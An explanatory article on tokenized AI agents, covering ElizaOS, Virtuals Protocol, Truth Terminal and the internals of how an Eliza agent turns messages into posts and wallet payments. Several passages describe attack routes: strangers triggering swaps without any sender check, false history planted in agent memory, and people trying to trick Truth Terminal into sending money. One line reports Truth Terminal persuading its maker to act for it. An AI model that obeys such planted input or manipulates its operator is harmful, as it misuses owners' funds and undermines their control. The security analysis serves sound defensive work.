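# ElizaOS, Virtuals Protocol and the platforms for launching tokenized AI agents

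## What a tokenized AI agent is, and where ElizaOS and Virtuals came from

A tokenized AI agent is a computer program with a tradable cryptocurrency issued in its name. The program uses a language model to choose actions, such as posting on social media or sending a payment, and ordinary code carries them out. ElizaOS is open-source software for building such agents. Virtuals Protocol is a platform where people build them, pay them for work and launch tokens for them. Both projects began work on agents in 2024 or shortly before, and their promoters usually call the agents autonomous.

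Finch is an imaginary AI agent with an account on X (formerly Twitter), where it posts about cryptocurrency markets and answers people who write to it. It can make payments from a wallet that holds $2,000 of cryptocurrency. There is also a token, FINCH, with a supply of a billion units. Each unit trades at a tenth of a cent, so the whole supply has a market value of $1 million. Ana, a programmer, set all this up and runs Finch on a rented server. A headline calling Finch a self-running AI worth a million dollars would confuse the agent with its token and overlook Ana's role in running it.

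### Four parts, four kinds of control

Finch consists of a language model, agent software, a wallet and a token, and a different person can control each.

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its only output is text. Ana rents hers. Finch's software sends text to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which charges for the reply. The company decides which models to offer, which requests to refuse and when to retire an old model. Ana could instead download an open-weight model such as Llama, whose numerical parameters Meta has published, and then no supplier could take it away from her.

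The agent software turns the model's text into actions. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern as a loop. At each step, the software assembles a context (*c*) from user prompts (*p*), outside data such as prices (*d*), fixed background knowledge (*k*) and the stored history of earlier exchanges (*h*). The model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions given that context, and the agent takes the most likely one. The software then adds the result to the context for the next step.

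Eliza is software of this kind. Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025) stress in *Eliza* that every part of it is a regular program, written in TypeScript, under its user's full control. "User" there means the operator, who installs and runs the software, not the people who chat with the agent on X. Ana writes a character file, which sets Finch's persona, model and connections, and she installs plugins, which are add-on packages that provide new sources of information or new actions. She can remove the payment action or switch Finch off entirely at any time.

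A blockchain, such as Ethereum, Solana or Base, is a ledger of accounts and payments that many computers keep in common, so no single bank runs it. A wallet is an account on such a ledger. It has a public address, to which anyone can send money, and a private key, a secret number used to sign outgoing payments. The network checks the signature but not who or what produced it, so any person or program with the key controls the wallet. Nobody can reverse a payment once it is on the ledger.

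Finch's key sits on Ana's server. Patlan and colleagues report that Eliza keeps private keys in a part of the system that the model cannot read, which stops the model from revealing the key in a post. The model can still select the payment action, and the software will then sign with the key, so Finch can spend the $2,000 without being able to read the key. Ana, or a thief with a copy of the key, could also spend the money without Finch's involvement.

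The last part is the token, which is in essence a smart contract with a list of who owns how many units. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs by the same rules for anyone who calls it. Holders can keep, transfer or sell their units. They get votes or a share of somebody's income only if a smart contract or legal agreement grants those rights.

### What the owner of a token owns

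Suppose an investor buys 600 million FINCH, 60% of the supply. He cannot edit Finch's character file, which is on Ana's server, or withdraw the $2,000, because he has no key. The $1 million is the latest price multiplied by the number of units, so there is no fund of that size for him to claim, and the figure would shrink quickly if he started selling. If Ana switches Finch off for good, FINCH can go on trading, because its contract runs on the blockchain and not on her server. If a thief copies the key and empties the wallet, Finch keeps posting and the investor still has his 600 million units. People may well buy FINCH because they enjoy Finch's posts, so the parts affect one another through the price, but that gives buyers no rights.

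According to Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026*, an agent token does not automatically give its holder shares in a company, ownership of the software or an enforceable claim on revenue. Virtuals can send a token's trading fees to the agent's own wallet, and a creator can assign fee rights to a particular builder, but neither arrangement pays ordinary holders simply for holding the token. Coin Bureau also notes that an agent on Virtuals can hold funds and do paid jobs without having a token.

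One way to give token holders control of an agent's money is a decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that decides by token vote and, in the purest form, uses a smart contract to carry out the result. If a contract controlled Finch's wallet and paid out only on a majority vote of FINCH holders, the investor with 60% would control the money, though still not the persona. "Autonomous" here refers to the contract's fixed rules, not to AI.

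Holders of Virtuals' own token, VIRTUAL, can vote on how the platform is run. According to Blockworks, a crypto news and research company that took the rules from Virtuals' white paper, holders get voting power by locking up VIRTUAL for a period. Any wallet with at least 0.10% of the total voting power can make a proposal. After 72 hours of comment and 72 hours of voting, the proposal passes if it has a simple majority and turnout reaches 25%. These votes concern the platform's direction, budget and upgrades, not what a particular agent posts or pays.

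Even at that level, the vote does not come with a general share of the income. Blockworks found no public right to a share of the fees or treasury. Coin Bureau, using figures from the data site DefiLlama, reported about $529,000 in fees for the 30 days to 7 October 2026. The Virtuals treasury kept about $160,000 of that, and no revenue was recorded for token holders.

### Truth Terminal, the forerunner

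Andy Ayrey made Truth Terminal, the bot that started the fashion for tokenized AI agents, from a version of Llama, without using Eliza or Virtuals. Helm, writing for The Information, describes Ayrey as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. According to Lazar (2024) in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, Ayrey trained the model further on his conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus and let it post on X. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates the first posts to June 2024. On 9 July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the account had posted.

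In October, someone created a token called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), based on a joke religion that recurred in Truth Terminal's posts. An X user asked the bot for an address where people could send it GOAT, and it replied with one. It eventually held about 1.93 million GOAT, which became worth more than $1 million when the price reached $0.52, and Truth Terminal became known as the first AI millionaire.

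*Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) describes the bot of that name as an autonomous chatbot that generates its content independently. Andreessen was the bot's best-known donor, and this description omits much of Ayrey's role. By Lazar's account, Ayrey filtered out racist posts and chose which posts the bot would reply to. The bot could act only through him, so the many people who tried to trick it into sending them money could not have succeeded. In an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey explained that he selects among branches of the model's output and steers towards the novel ones. He added that he was "unclear on where the agent is", whether in the model, in its ideas or in the bot.

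Lazar, Protos and even Andreessen's firm agree that an anonymous person, not the bot, created GOAT. The model wrote the words, while Ayrey ran the software and controlled the money. Patlan and colleagues class Truth Terminal as an early agent in decentralized finance, meaning trading and lending through smart contracts, but that description fits its reputation better than the way it worked.

### Virtuals: from a gaming guild to agents

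Virtuals grew out of PathDAO, which Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol?* describes as a gaming guild established in 2021. On its announcement channel, PathDAO said it aimed to build the most extensive gaming network and community. According to Coin Bureau, the name changed in the last quarter of 2023. Datawallet reports that the project turned to AI agents in January 2024 and launched on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, in March.

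Virtuals' own statements at the time support only part of this. *Virtual protocol unveils* (2024), a post Virtuals paid for on the crypto news site The Block, appeared on 1 March 2024. It introduces Virtuals as the former PathDAO, which raised $16 million in 2021, so the new name was in use by March 2024. But it describes the product as a library of characters for games. Contributors would supply a character's voice, looks or language model, human validators would compare each submission with the current version, and game developers would pay per use. The first application was AI Waifu, a virtual girlfriend, with a token sale from 4 to 7 March on a different network, Blast. The post does not mention Base. Virtuals could still have launched its platform there in March, since an application and its platform can use different networks, but the date still depends on Datawallet.

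Characters that handled money came later. According to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, Virtuals gave one of its agents, Luna, the ability to trade tokens and send out its own token, LUNA. In one campaign, Luna sent LUNA to people who had put a Base wallet address in their X profile. The price of LUNA rose steeply, and activity increased on the Virtuals launchpad, where creators issue tokens for their agents. Four Pillars calls Luna's payments autonomous, but that description doesn't establish who decided to run the campaign or whether anyone checked the payments before they went out.

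### Eliza, ai16z and ElizaOS

Gao and colleagues date the launch of Eliza to July 2024. ai16z, an organisation and investment fund built around the software, followed in October, with a Solana token of the same name. The name played on a16z, the usual short form of Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Patlan and colleagues say that the success of Truth Terminal led to the creation of Eliza, but the dates only partly support this. In July 2024 Truth Terminal had been posting for about a month, and GOAT was still three months away. The excitement of October came too late to explain the first version of the software, though it may help to explain ai16z.

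Unchained's *ai16z is rebranding as ElizaOS after request from venture firm a16z* reports that Chris Dixon, a managing partner at a16z's crypto arm, said the firm had no connection with ai16z and had asked it to change its name because it was causing confusion. Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, announced the new name, ElizaOS, on the project's Discord channel and in a post on X, dated 28 January 2025, that ForkLog reproduces. Until then, the software had been called Eliza and the token ai16z. ElizaOS became the name of the software and, once holders had converted their old units, of the token too. Below, "Eliza" always means the software.

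On 4 August 2026 Walters declared the token "dead". Cryptoast's *ElizaOS* reports that the foundation was dissolving after spending its last money to settle a lawsuit, and that Walters promised never to associate Eliza with a token again. He also said that he owned the intellectual property and would continue working on open-source agents. By his account, token holders had never owned any part of the software. The software does not depend on the token, since the code is public and operators can keep running their existing Eliza agents.

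### Autonomy, one act at a time

Gao and colleagues define an agent as a system that autonomously determines its own course of execution under a user's instructions. Horowitz and Andreessen used the same word for a bot whose maker chose which posts it answered. Because the word covers both, it doesn't help much in judging what an agent does by itself. Autonomy here means only the set of acts that an agent carries out without approval. Approval means a person's consent to one particular act before it happens.

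Several things that look like approval do not meet this definition. Ana may have told Finch to post every hour, but if nobody read the three-o'clock post before it appeared, nobody approved it. Blanket permission does not count either. According to the documentation for Base's *Virtuals Plugin*, which lets software create and manage agents on Virtuals, the user approves a login once per session and the plugin reuses the resulting credential for later calls. Approving the login does not approve each of those calls, and whether a call needs separate approval has to be checked case by case. The ability to step in afterwards is not approval either, and it is limited, because Ana can delete a bad post but cannot recall a payment.

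Ayrey told CIP that Truth Terminal had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf. Under the same definition, those actions were his, however persuasive the model was.

The result is a list of acts rather than a grade. Finch might post without approval, need Ana's consent for any payment above $50, and have no access to the FINCH contract. Two agents built with the same software can have quite different lists. Gao and colleagues count keeping a human in the loop among the features Eliza supports, but an operator can leave it out. They describe a fully developed agent as one that plans and carries out a whole task with no human intervention, and at the start of 2025 they placed Eliza well short of that, between the first and second of three stages. One can therefore learn little about a particular agent from the name of its framework or the word "autonomous". Finding out which acts happen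 without a person's approval requires checking the agent's software, accounts, wallet and token.

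## How an Eliza agent turns a message into an action

Suppose Ana built Finch with Eliza and connected it to Telegram, a messaging app, and somebody sends it "swap 1 SOL for USDC". SOL is the currency of the Solana blockchain, and USDC is a token that its issuer keeps worth about one US dollar. A swap exchanges one for the other through a smart contract. Finch's software goes through about a dozen steps between receiving the message and making the swap. Ordinary code determines what happens at most of these steps, and the language model determines what happens at a few.

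The project publishes its code and documentation under the name elizaOS. Its *Message Processing Flow* describes each step of the current design. The manual for an older release, 0.25.9, includes more of the code for some of these steps.

### The character file and the plugins

Before Finch can receive anything, Ana writes its character file. elizaOS gives a name, a short biography and a list of plugins as the minimum. An invented file for Finch, with one line of standing instructions added, might look like this:

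```json
{
  "name": "Finch",
  "bio": ["Writes short posts about cryptocurrency markets."],
  "system": "Answer questions about markets. Never promise profits.",
  "plugins": [
    "@elizaos/plugin-openai",
    "@elizaos/plugin-telegram",
    "@elizaos/plugin-solana"
  ]
}
```

The name, biography and instructions go into the prompt, the text the model reads when the software calls it. The instruction never to promise profits may influence what the model writes, but this file adds no code that checks Finch's replies against it. The runtime loads the code of every plugin on the plugin list, so if Ana deletes the Solana line, Finch has no swap action, whatever anyone writes to it. The plugin list is therefore a better guide than the persona to what an agent can do.

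Ana can also replace the prompt templates, which consist of fixed text with gaps for current information. elizaOS supplies four: one for deciding whether to respond, one for writing a reply and choosing actions, one for reviewing a conversation afterwards and one for composing social-media posts. Two agents with the same plugins can behave quite differently if their operators have rewritten the templates.

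A plugin can contain actions, providers, evaluators and services. Services, such as a web browser or a speech transcriber, run in the background. Gao and colleagues show a Solana plugin with six actions, two providers and an evaluator. One action swaps tokens and another transfers them to somebody else. Even if Ana only wanted swaps, she gets transfers as well unless she changes the plugin, because the start-up code in elizaOS's *Core Runtime* registers every action that a plugin contains. The runtime loads databases first, then model suppliers, and connections to platforms such as Telegram last.

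### From the message to the prompt

The Telegram connection receives the message and passes it to the runtime. In older releases, this connecting code is a separate type of component called a client. The runtime then runs several checks in ordinary code. It drops the message if Finch itself sent it, so that Finch doesn't answer itself in a loop. It saves the message in a database with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text and makes it possible to search for similar messages later. If somebody has muted Finch in this chat, the runtime ignores the message unless it contains Finch's name.

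The runtime then determines whether Finch should answer. In a private chat, the code has Finch always answer by default, without calling a model to decide. In a group chat, the runtime sends the recent messages and Finch's persona to a small language model, which returns a decision to respond or ignore.

None of these checks establishes whether the sender has any right to Finch's money. If Ana asks for the swap, her request is her approval, but the software goes through the same steps for a stranger, without approval from anyone who owns the money. A plugin's author can add a check on the sender. Newer versions of the software also allow pre-evaluators, which run before the rest of the processing and can block or rewrite a message, but Ana would have to install or write one.

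Next, the runtime builds the prompt from the output of the providers, each of which is ordinary code that fetches one kind of information. The Solana plugin's wallet provider returns the account's holdings and their total value in SOL and dollars. elizaOS lists 17 more providers in the standard message-handling package, including ones for the time, the recent messages, the people in the chat and the available actions. A few providers have psychological names. One in the list is called ANXIETY, and Gao and colleagues describe a "Boredom Provider" that calculates a boredom level from recent messages. These names refer to information that code adds to the prompt and are not evidence that the agent feels anything.

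Finch's memory also reaches the model through providers. According to elizaOS, the prompt includes recent messages by default but not stored facts, which the runtime adds only when code requests them by name. For release 0.25.9, elizaOS's *Agent Runtime* describes a separate memory for each platform, so a conversation on Telegram does not automatically appear in a prompt for X. The runtime can also search documents Ana has supplied and add the passages closest in meaning to the message. Code selects all this material, but outsiders wrote much of it. Patlan and colleagues found that false history in an agent's memory can mislead it later.

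### The model names an action

The runtime now sends the finished prompt to a larger model, which returns text divided into labelled fields. These contain the model's stated reasoning, the names of the actions to take and the reply to send. Another field can name extra providers whose information the model needs. For Finch, the action field might contain EXECUTE_SWAP and the reply field "Swapping 1 SOL for USDC now."

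The model has more influence at this step than at any other. Given the same prompt, it could have named only REPLY, the action for ordinary answers, and written a question about which exchange to use. It could also have named the transfer action by mistake.

The runtime then checks the form of the model's response. If the reasoning or the actions are missing, the runtime prompts the model again, up to three times. It also discards the reply if a newer message has arrived in the same chat. For example, if Ana sends "wait" while the model is still writing, the runtime discards the first reply. It would do the same if she sent "thanks", because it compares IDs, not what the messages mean. The swap request is still among the recent messages, so the model could name the swap again in its next reply.

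The model does not always write an action's exact name. Gao and colleagues give EXECUTE_SWAP three "similes", or alternative names: SWAP_TOKENS, TOKEN_SWAP and TRADE_TOKENS. If the model writes one of these, the runtime can still find the right action. elizaOS describes similes as aliases for "fuzzy matching", or approximate matching.

According to Gao and colleagues, similes trigger an action only after the system has worked out what the user wants, so the user doesn't have to type them. Somebody could write "turn some of my SOL into dollars", use none of the listed names, and still get a swap. A longer list of similes makes it less likely that a loosely worded choice by the model leads to nothing, which is useful but also risky when the action spends money.

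The words and the action are in separate fields, so they may not match. elizaOS's *Actions* reproduces a sample exchange from a character file in which a user asks for help transferring SOL. The agent asks for the recipient and the amount, but its reply already names the action SEND_SOL. An agent can also announce a swap while the action field contains only REPLY. An agent's post claiming a trade is therefore weak evidence that the trade happened, but the claim can be checked against the blockchain's ledger.

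### Validation and the handler

The plugin's author writes two functions for every action. One, "validate", returns true if the action can run in the current situation and false if it can't. The other, the handler, carries out the action.

Validation is often less strict than the word suggests. The image-generation action in release 0.25.9 passes validation if the message contains "generate", "create", "draw" or "make an image", so "create a budget for me" would pass. In another image plugin, printed by Gao and colleagues, validation succeeds if the settings contain at least one of several API keys (the passwords that software uses for paid online services), and neither test involves a person's consent.

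elizaOS shows no separate validation step between the model's reply and the handler. Validation may instead shorten the list of actions given to the model. The printed functions would suit that purpose, since they receive the incoming message and not the model's reply. Such a function can remove the swap from the list when Finch has no wallet, but it cannot catch a wrong amount that the model supplies afterwards.

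The handler is the last place to check a transaction before money moves. In the excerpt printed by Gao and colleagues, the swap handler gets a trust score from a provider and stops if the score is below a set minimum, so the code can block a swap that the model chose. The same plugin includes code that calculates how much to buy at low, medium or high conviction, and the amount is zero if there is no conviction.

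A handler can also call the model again. The handler for CONTINUE, an action that extends a conversation, does this to write the agent's next reply. If a swap handler used the model to extract "1", "SOL" and "USDC" from the message, the model would in effect set the amount, and a misreading could turn 1 SOL into 10. Anyone reviewing an action that spends money therefore has to check its handler for model calls.

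Gao and colleagues call thorough validation and error handling essential because actions can have financial consequences, but the framework leaves that work to whoever writes the action. One of their three design principles is "Roughness is better", meaning that a simple but slightly incomplete solution is better than a complete one that is hard to maintain. That principle is sensible for a small team building chatbots quickly, but less reassuring for code that signs payments.

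The standard sequence doesn't pause to ask Ana for confirmation. She could add a pause using the standard package, which includes an action called CHOOSE_OPTION that presents a list of choices and a provider that tracks the choices still open. A swap handler could save the request, offer "confirm" and "cancel", and wait. The package also has actions that change the agent's settings and its users' roles. The model's output can include these actions too, so they belong on the list of actions to check, although they move no money.

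### What the software stores afterwards

Evaluators run only after the exchange is over and any action has finished, so elizaOS's *Evaluators* recommends them for analysis and not for critical operations. For example, an evaluator can record a swap but runs too late to prevent it.

The fact evaluator in release 0.25.9 shows how the model and the code divide this work. The conversation length setting determines how many recent messages the agent considers, and the evaluator runs each time half that number have passed. Gao and colleagues set it to 32 in their minimal example, so the evaluator runs every 16 messages. The model reads the recent conversation, lists the claims it finds, labels each one a lasting fact, a changeable status or an opinion, and marks those already known. The code then saves only the new facts.

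elizaOS's *Fact Evaluator* states that the software can update a status as it changes, but the printed code throws statuses away before it saves anything. If a user mentions that he has finished a marathon course and is now training for a triathlon, only the marathon goes into the fact store.

No step in that code checks whether a claim is true. One of the sample answers given to the model as a guide is itself wrong. It records a marathon time of just under four hours, though the runner said it took him a little over three. If a stranger tells Finch that he is Ana's business partner, the model may label the claim a fact, and the code will then save it.

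The current design has one standard evaluator, called reflection. It extracts facts, updates a record of who knows whom and assesses the conversation. It runs once the number of messages exceeds a quarter of the conversation length, which is eight with the setting above. The software adds entries to a database, and some of them may appear in later prompts. elizaOS calls this learning, although the language model's parameters do not change.

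### Whether the agent has goals

In release 0.25.9, a "goal" is a database record with a name, a list of objectives and a status of in progress, done or failed. The runtime puts current goals into the prompt as text. After an exchange, the goal evaluator prompts the model to identify which objectives the conversation has completed, and code updates the records.

That code applies the model's answer only to goals and objectives that already exist. If the model proposes a new goal, the code finds no matching record and drops the proposal. The model can use this evaluator to mark an objective as complete but not to create a new one. Goals have to come from somewhere else, such as Ana or a plugin.

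The current standard elizaOS package lists neither a goal provider nor a goal evaluator, although a plugin can add both. Ana could still write "increase the value of your wallet" in Finch's character file. The model would read that sentence each time the runtime called it and might choose its actions accordingly. The model does not run between calls, so it cannot work toward that aim then. A standard Eliza agent therefore has no goals beyond the text in its prompts and the routines developers have programmed.

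### What starts an agent when nobody writes to it

Those routines can make an agent look as if it acts of its own accord. According to elizaOS's *Background Tasks*, a developer writes a task worker, a piece of code that does one job, and then creates a task that sets when the runtime runs it. A one-time task disappears after it runs, while a recurring task repeats at a set interval, such as every hour or day, until a person or some code deletes it. The runtime stores tasks in its database.

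Ana could write a worker that fetches the price of SOL every hour and has the model decide whether to swap. She would give permission for swaps in general rather than approve each one. An agent can similarly post to social media using a timer and a posting template, with settings specific to each platform's plugin.

Messages can also set up tasks. elizaOS gives the example of an action called SCHEDULE_REPORT, whose handler creates a task to produce an analytics report for a list of recipients. If Finch had an action like that, a stranger's request might lead to work that ran after the conversation had ended. One worker can also create a task for the next. But a developer has to write and register each worker before the runtime can use it, so the model can only start jobs that people have already programmed.

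### The limits and tests reported in 2025

Gao and colleagues list the lack of an explicit workflow system among Eliza's limitations. A workflow is a sequence of steps that a developer fixes in advance, for example to collect data from several sources every morning, summarise them and publish the result. They recommend two other products, Dify and Coze, for such routines. A workflow leaves an agent less autonomy because the code sets the order of the steps, while an Eliza agent normally depends on the model to name suitable actions each time.

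Later versions partly fill the gap. The model can name several actions in one reply, and elizaOS describes chains in which one action uses the results of another. A developer who wants a fixed order can program a series of tasks, each of which creates the next.

Gao and colleagues also report a test of Eliza on GAIA, a set of questions that people find conceptually simple but that require web browsing, tools and reasoning over several steps. Three identical Eliza agents answered each question and voted. Gao and colleagues call the result moderate. Eliza averaged 19.42%, against 29% for OpenAI's GPT-4o with plugins and 49.33% for a rival system called Langfun. On the hardest of the three levels, Eliza scored 4.36%, GPT-4o 14.58% and Langfun 25%.

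The averages in that table are not all calculated the same way. Eliza's is the plain mean of its scores on the three levels. Plain means for GPT-4o and Langfun would be 27.1% and 44.9%, which leaves the order unchanged but narrows the gaps. More importantly, the test description omits which model the Eliza agents used, so readers cannot tell how much of the score came from the framework. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models in the table, are also long out of date, and an Eliza agent using a 2026 model could score very differently.

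GAIA does not test whether an agent can handle cryptocurrency safely either. For that, Gao and colleagues listed abilities that an agent should have, from creating wallets to planning whole tasks, but reported no scores. They also called it paramount that developers attack their own agents first, to find behaviour that could damage property.

Gao and colleagues compared Eliza with other cryptocurrency frameworks, including Virtuals' GAME. Eliza scored highest for its choice of models, blockchain support, functions and social-media connections. The scores, from 0 to 10, are the subjective ratings of just over 50 AI researchers and senior blockchain developers. Gao and colleagues, several of whom work for Eliza Labs, do not explain how they chose the raters. The ratings may fairly reflect Eliza's reputation at the start of 2025, but they do not measure how often its agents carry out a request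 correctly.

### How the software changed

The official repository is elizaOS/eliza on GitHub, but it has many forks, or copies, and old manuals remain online, so version numbers matter. elizaOS's documentation divides mainly between versions 0.x and 1.x, and includes a guide for developers who need to convert their plugins.

A sample reply in release 0.25.9 names one action, while the current reply format allows several, so one message can now trigger a series of actions. Connections to Telegram or X, formerly a separate kind of component, are now ordinary plugins. The standard package has also replaced the separate fact and goal evaluators with reflection.

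Gao and colleagues had also listed support for more programming languages as future work. By March 2026 the elizaOS repository contained Python and Rust versions of the core alongside the original TypeScript, and elizaOS described the three as interchangeable for developers. A copy of the project's introductory page stored in a fork in August 2026 again calls Eliza a TypeScript framework, though this wording alone does not show that the project dropped Python and Rust.

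On that August page, elizaOS also presents an "agentic operating system" that includes a command-line tool, cloud services and an Eliza app that people can open in a browser or download. Versions that start up as a complete Linux or Android system are in a separate repository. elizaOS says developers can still use the core without the command-line tool or a dashboard.

"An Eliza agent" can therefore mean the ready-made app, an agent on the project's cloud or a program like Finch that its operator assembled from plugins. The operator may also be running an old release or modified code. Checking a particular agent's software means finding its version, its plugin list and the handlers for any actions that matter.

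## Connecting an Eliza agent to social accounts, and what it posts without approval

Finch can post on X only if Ana gives its software the credentials for an account there. X checks the credentials sent with each request, but they don't show whether a person read the post first. What Finch publishes without approval therefore depends on the code and settings on Ana's server, as long as X allows the account.

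### Access to the account

Early versions of Eliza logged in to X roughly as a person does. The operator put the account's username, password and email address in a settings file. The software used them to log in and saved the resulting cookies, small pieces of data that let a website recognise a browser that has already logged in. This method needed no permission from X, but anyone who copied the file could take over the account, and a change to X's login page could stop the agent from logging in.

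Later versions use X's API, its official interface for other people's programs. To follow ElizaOS's *Developer Guide* for the X plugin, which still has Twitter in its name, Ana applies to X for a developer account. Once accepted, she registers an app and gives it permission to read and write. X then issues two secret strings that identify the app and two that let it act for one particular account. All four are for OAuth 1.0a, a standard that lets a program use an account without knowing its password. The plugin does not accept the equivalent strings for the newer OAuth 2.0.

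The official API has not entirely replaced the older methods. After checking the four strings, the client code in the guide also starts a scraper, a program that collects data from a website without using its API. An operator with API keys therefore can't assume that everything her agent does on X goes through the API.

ElizaOS also lists ready-made connectors for Discord, Telegram and Farcaster, a social network that registers its accounts on a blockchain. Discord and Telegram offer bot accounts, each with its own "token", here a secret string unrelated to cryptocurrency. On Farcaster, the account's owner authorises a separate signing key for the program. On all three platforms, anyone who has the token or key can post as the agent.

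According to elizaOS, the current runtime copies the secrets for Discord, Telegram and Slack into environment variables, which are named settings that any plugin running in the same program can read. The X plugin takes its secrets from its own part of the configuration and uses environment variables only if an entry is missing there. Ana also has to install the X plugin separately, so adding X keys to Finch's configuration isn't enough to connect Finch to X.

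### Posts on a timer

The plugin has one loop for writing posts and another for reading and answering other people's posts. When Finch starts, the posting code checks whether Ana has turned posting on. If she has, the code picks a waiting time, by default between 90 and 180 minutes with some random variation. It then builds a prompt from Finch's persona, Ana's sample posts, recent posts and trending topics, and the model writes a post. The code splits the post into a thread if it is too long, sends it to X and sets the next timer.

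At the default interval, Finch would publish roughly 8 to 16 posts a day. The posting times are set in code, and the model writes the text using Ana's sample posts as a style guide. Each post is published without her approval.

According to elizaOS, a newer connector checks drafted posts against content policies before publishing them. This check might stop an abusive post, but it runs in an automatic loop that doesn't pause for a person's approval.

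### Replies to other people

When somebody mentions Finch or sends it a direct message, the plugin fetches the conversation, the runtime processes it, and the plugin posts the result as a reply. Finch may also answer people who never addressed it. The guide's code fetches up to 100 posts from Finch's home timeline, the stream of posts that X shows to that account. It removes reposts and anything Finch has already handled, and by default ranks the rest by a score:

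score = 3 × author + 2 × recency + 5 × relevance

Each component runs from 0 to 10, so the maximum is 100. An ordinary author starts at 5 and gains 2 points for a verified account, 1 for having more than 10,000 followers, and 1 for an earlier exchange with Finch. Authors on Ana's list of target users get 10. Recency starts at 10 and falls by half a point an hour, reaching zero after 20 hours.

Suppose a verified account with 50,000 followers posted something four hours ago that rates 6 for relevance. Author and recency each score 8, so the weighted total is 24 + 16 + 30 = 70. An equally relevant new post from an unknown account gets 15 + 20 + 30 = 65. The score favours fresh posts on Finch's subject, even from unknown accounts. It does not measure honesty, so a cryptocurrency scam could rank high for an agent that posts about cryptocurrency. Another function then decides whether Finch should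 respond, and if so, the model writes the reply.

### What is on by default

ElizaOS gives these defaults for the X plugin, without a release number beside the list:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| TWITTER_POST_ENABLE | false | No posts on a timer |
| TWITTER_POST_INTERVAL_MIN and _MAX | 90 and 180 minutes | Time between posts, once posting is on |
| TWITTER_SEARCH_ENABLE | true | Reads the timeline for posts to answer |
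| TWITTER_AUTO_RESPOND_MENTIONS | true | Answers mentions |
| TWITTER_AUTO_RESPOND_REPLIES | true | Answers replies |
| TWITTER_ENABLE_ACTION_PROCESSING | false | No likes, reposts or quotes from the timeline |
| TWITTER_DRY_RUN | false | Posts are real |

If Ana enters her credentials and changes nothing else, Finch won't start posts of its own, but it will reply to strangers without anyone's approval. An agent with posting turned off can therefore still publish replies, which are riskier than posts because outsiders write much of the model's input.

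Setting names vary more than their values across editions of the plugin's documentation. In one edition, ElizaOS calls the posting switch TWITTER_ENABLE_POST, again with posting and dry run both off and an interval of 90 to 180 minutes. Ana needs the name her copy of the plugin uses, since a setting under the wrong name may have no effect.

Agents that people built from an example may also depart from the defaults. A sample bot from elizaOS has posting turned on, publishes its first post as soon as it starts and then waits 120 to 240 minutes between posts. These settings are in the sample's character file and, according to the guide, override environment variables. Ana could set posting to false in her environment variables and still have an agent that posts, because the character file sets it to true.

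In the guide's code, the "action" in TWITTER_ENABLE_ACTION_PROCESSING means liking, reposting or quoting. If Ana turns the setting on, the plugin scores the possible actions every 240 minutes and carries out only the highest-scoring one, so Finch would take at most six actions a day.

The setting doesn't turn off Eliza's actions in general, such as token swaps. In the reply flow that elizaOS describes, the runtime processes a mention, and the model can choose any available action. The guide's sample reply function only uses the model to generate text, so it could not start a swap on its own. Before Ana gives Finch a wallet, she needs to check which of these methods her version uses.

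### Dry run, approval and narrower settings

In a dry run, the plugin writes Finch's posts to a log instead of sending them to X, so Ana can see what it would have posted. elizaOS tells developers to always use this mode for tests, but it is off by default, and an operator who doesn't turn it on will post the tests publicly. The guide shows the dry-run check in the function that sends new posts but omits the code for the function that sends replies, so it is worth testing a reply too before relying on this mode.

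Dry run holds back every draft and gives Ana no way to release one after she reads it. The guide lists no approval mode among its settings. Gao and colleagues say that Eliza supports a human in the loop, but they describe no approval step for posts. Ana could write a queue that saves each draft, sends it to her on Telegram and posts it only when she confirms.

Reviewing a queue of ten timed posts a day, at half a minute each, would take five minutes, although a comment on the market may be stale if Ana reads it only after lunch. Replies could take much longer. The plugin handles up to 10 interactions per run, and the interval between runs is 15 to 30, presumably in minutes. That allows 480 to 960 replies a day, or four to eight hours of reading at the same pace. Few agents will reach that limit, but a popular one could easily produce more drafts than one person wants to check.

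A simpler option is to post on a timer and turn off all three reply settings. Finch then can't hold a conversation, and nobody can steer it simply by writing to it. Outsiders could still influence its posts somewhat through the trending topics in the posting prompt.

Ana could also let Finch answer only certain people. One edition of ElizaOS describes TWITTER_TARGET_USERS as a list of specific users to interact with. But in the guide's scoring code, the list only raises an author's score, so she should check that her version ignores everyone else. Another example in the guide uses a main account that posts and a support account that answers. This keeps careless replies off the main account but means running both.

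With full replies, Finch answers within minutes and Ana does no routine work. If she checks the replies, she does so after they are published, and people may have copied or acted on a bad one before she deletes it.

### How failures show

A restart or a failed connection can cause repeated replies. The guide's code keeps its list of handled posts in working memory, so restarting Finch empties the list. Finch may then answer the same people again unless another part of the plugin checks the account's history. If the connection fails after X publishes a post but before X confirms it, the retry code treats this as a network error and may send the post again, although X may reject an exact copy.

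Answers to spam are harder to catch because each one can look normal by itself. If the other account is also an agent and both answer replies by default, each answer prompts another. The runtime drops an agent's own messages but not another agent's, so the exchange continues until a model chooses to ignore a message, one of the limits takes effect or an operator steps in.

X also sets limits. When it reports too many requests, the guide's queue pauses for 15 minutes unless X gives another time. If X refuses a request for lack of permission, the code logs the refusal and does not try again. If X suspended Finch and Ana wasn't reading the log, she might first hear of it from one of Finch's followers. Finch could no longer post on X, though its server and wallet would keep working.

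### X suspends Eliza Labs

X suspended the accounts of Eliza Labs and its founder, Walters, in June 2025. On 27 August they filed an antitrust suit against X in a federal court in California. According to the legal news service MLex (2025), they claimed that X had suspended them to make them buy an expensive developer's licence, and that the licence demand was a pretext for shutting out small and open-source competitors. They said X had asked for up to $50,000 a month, according to *ElizaOS token skyrockets by 150% after its X account was restored* (2025), an article republished by the crypto exchange MEXC.

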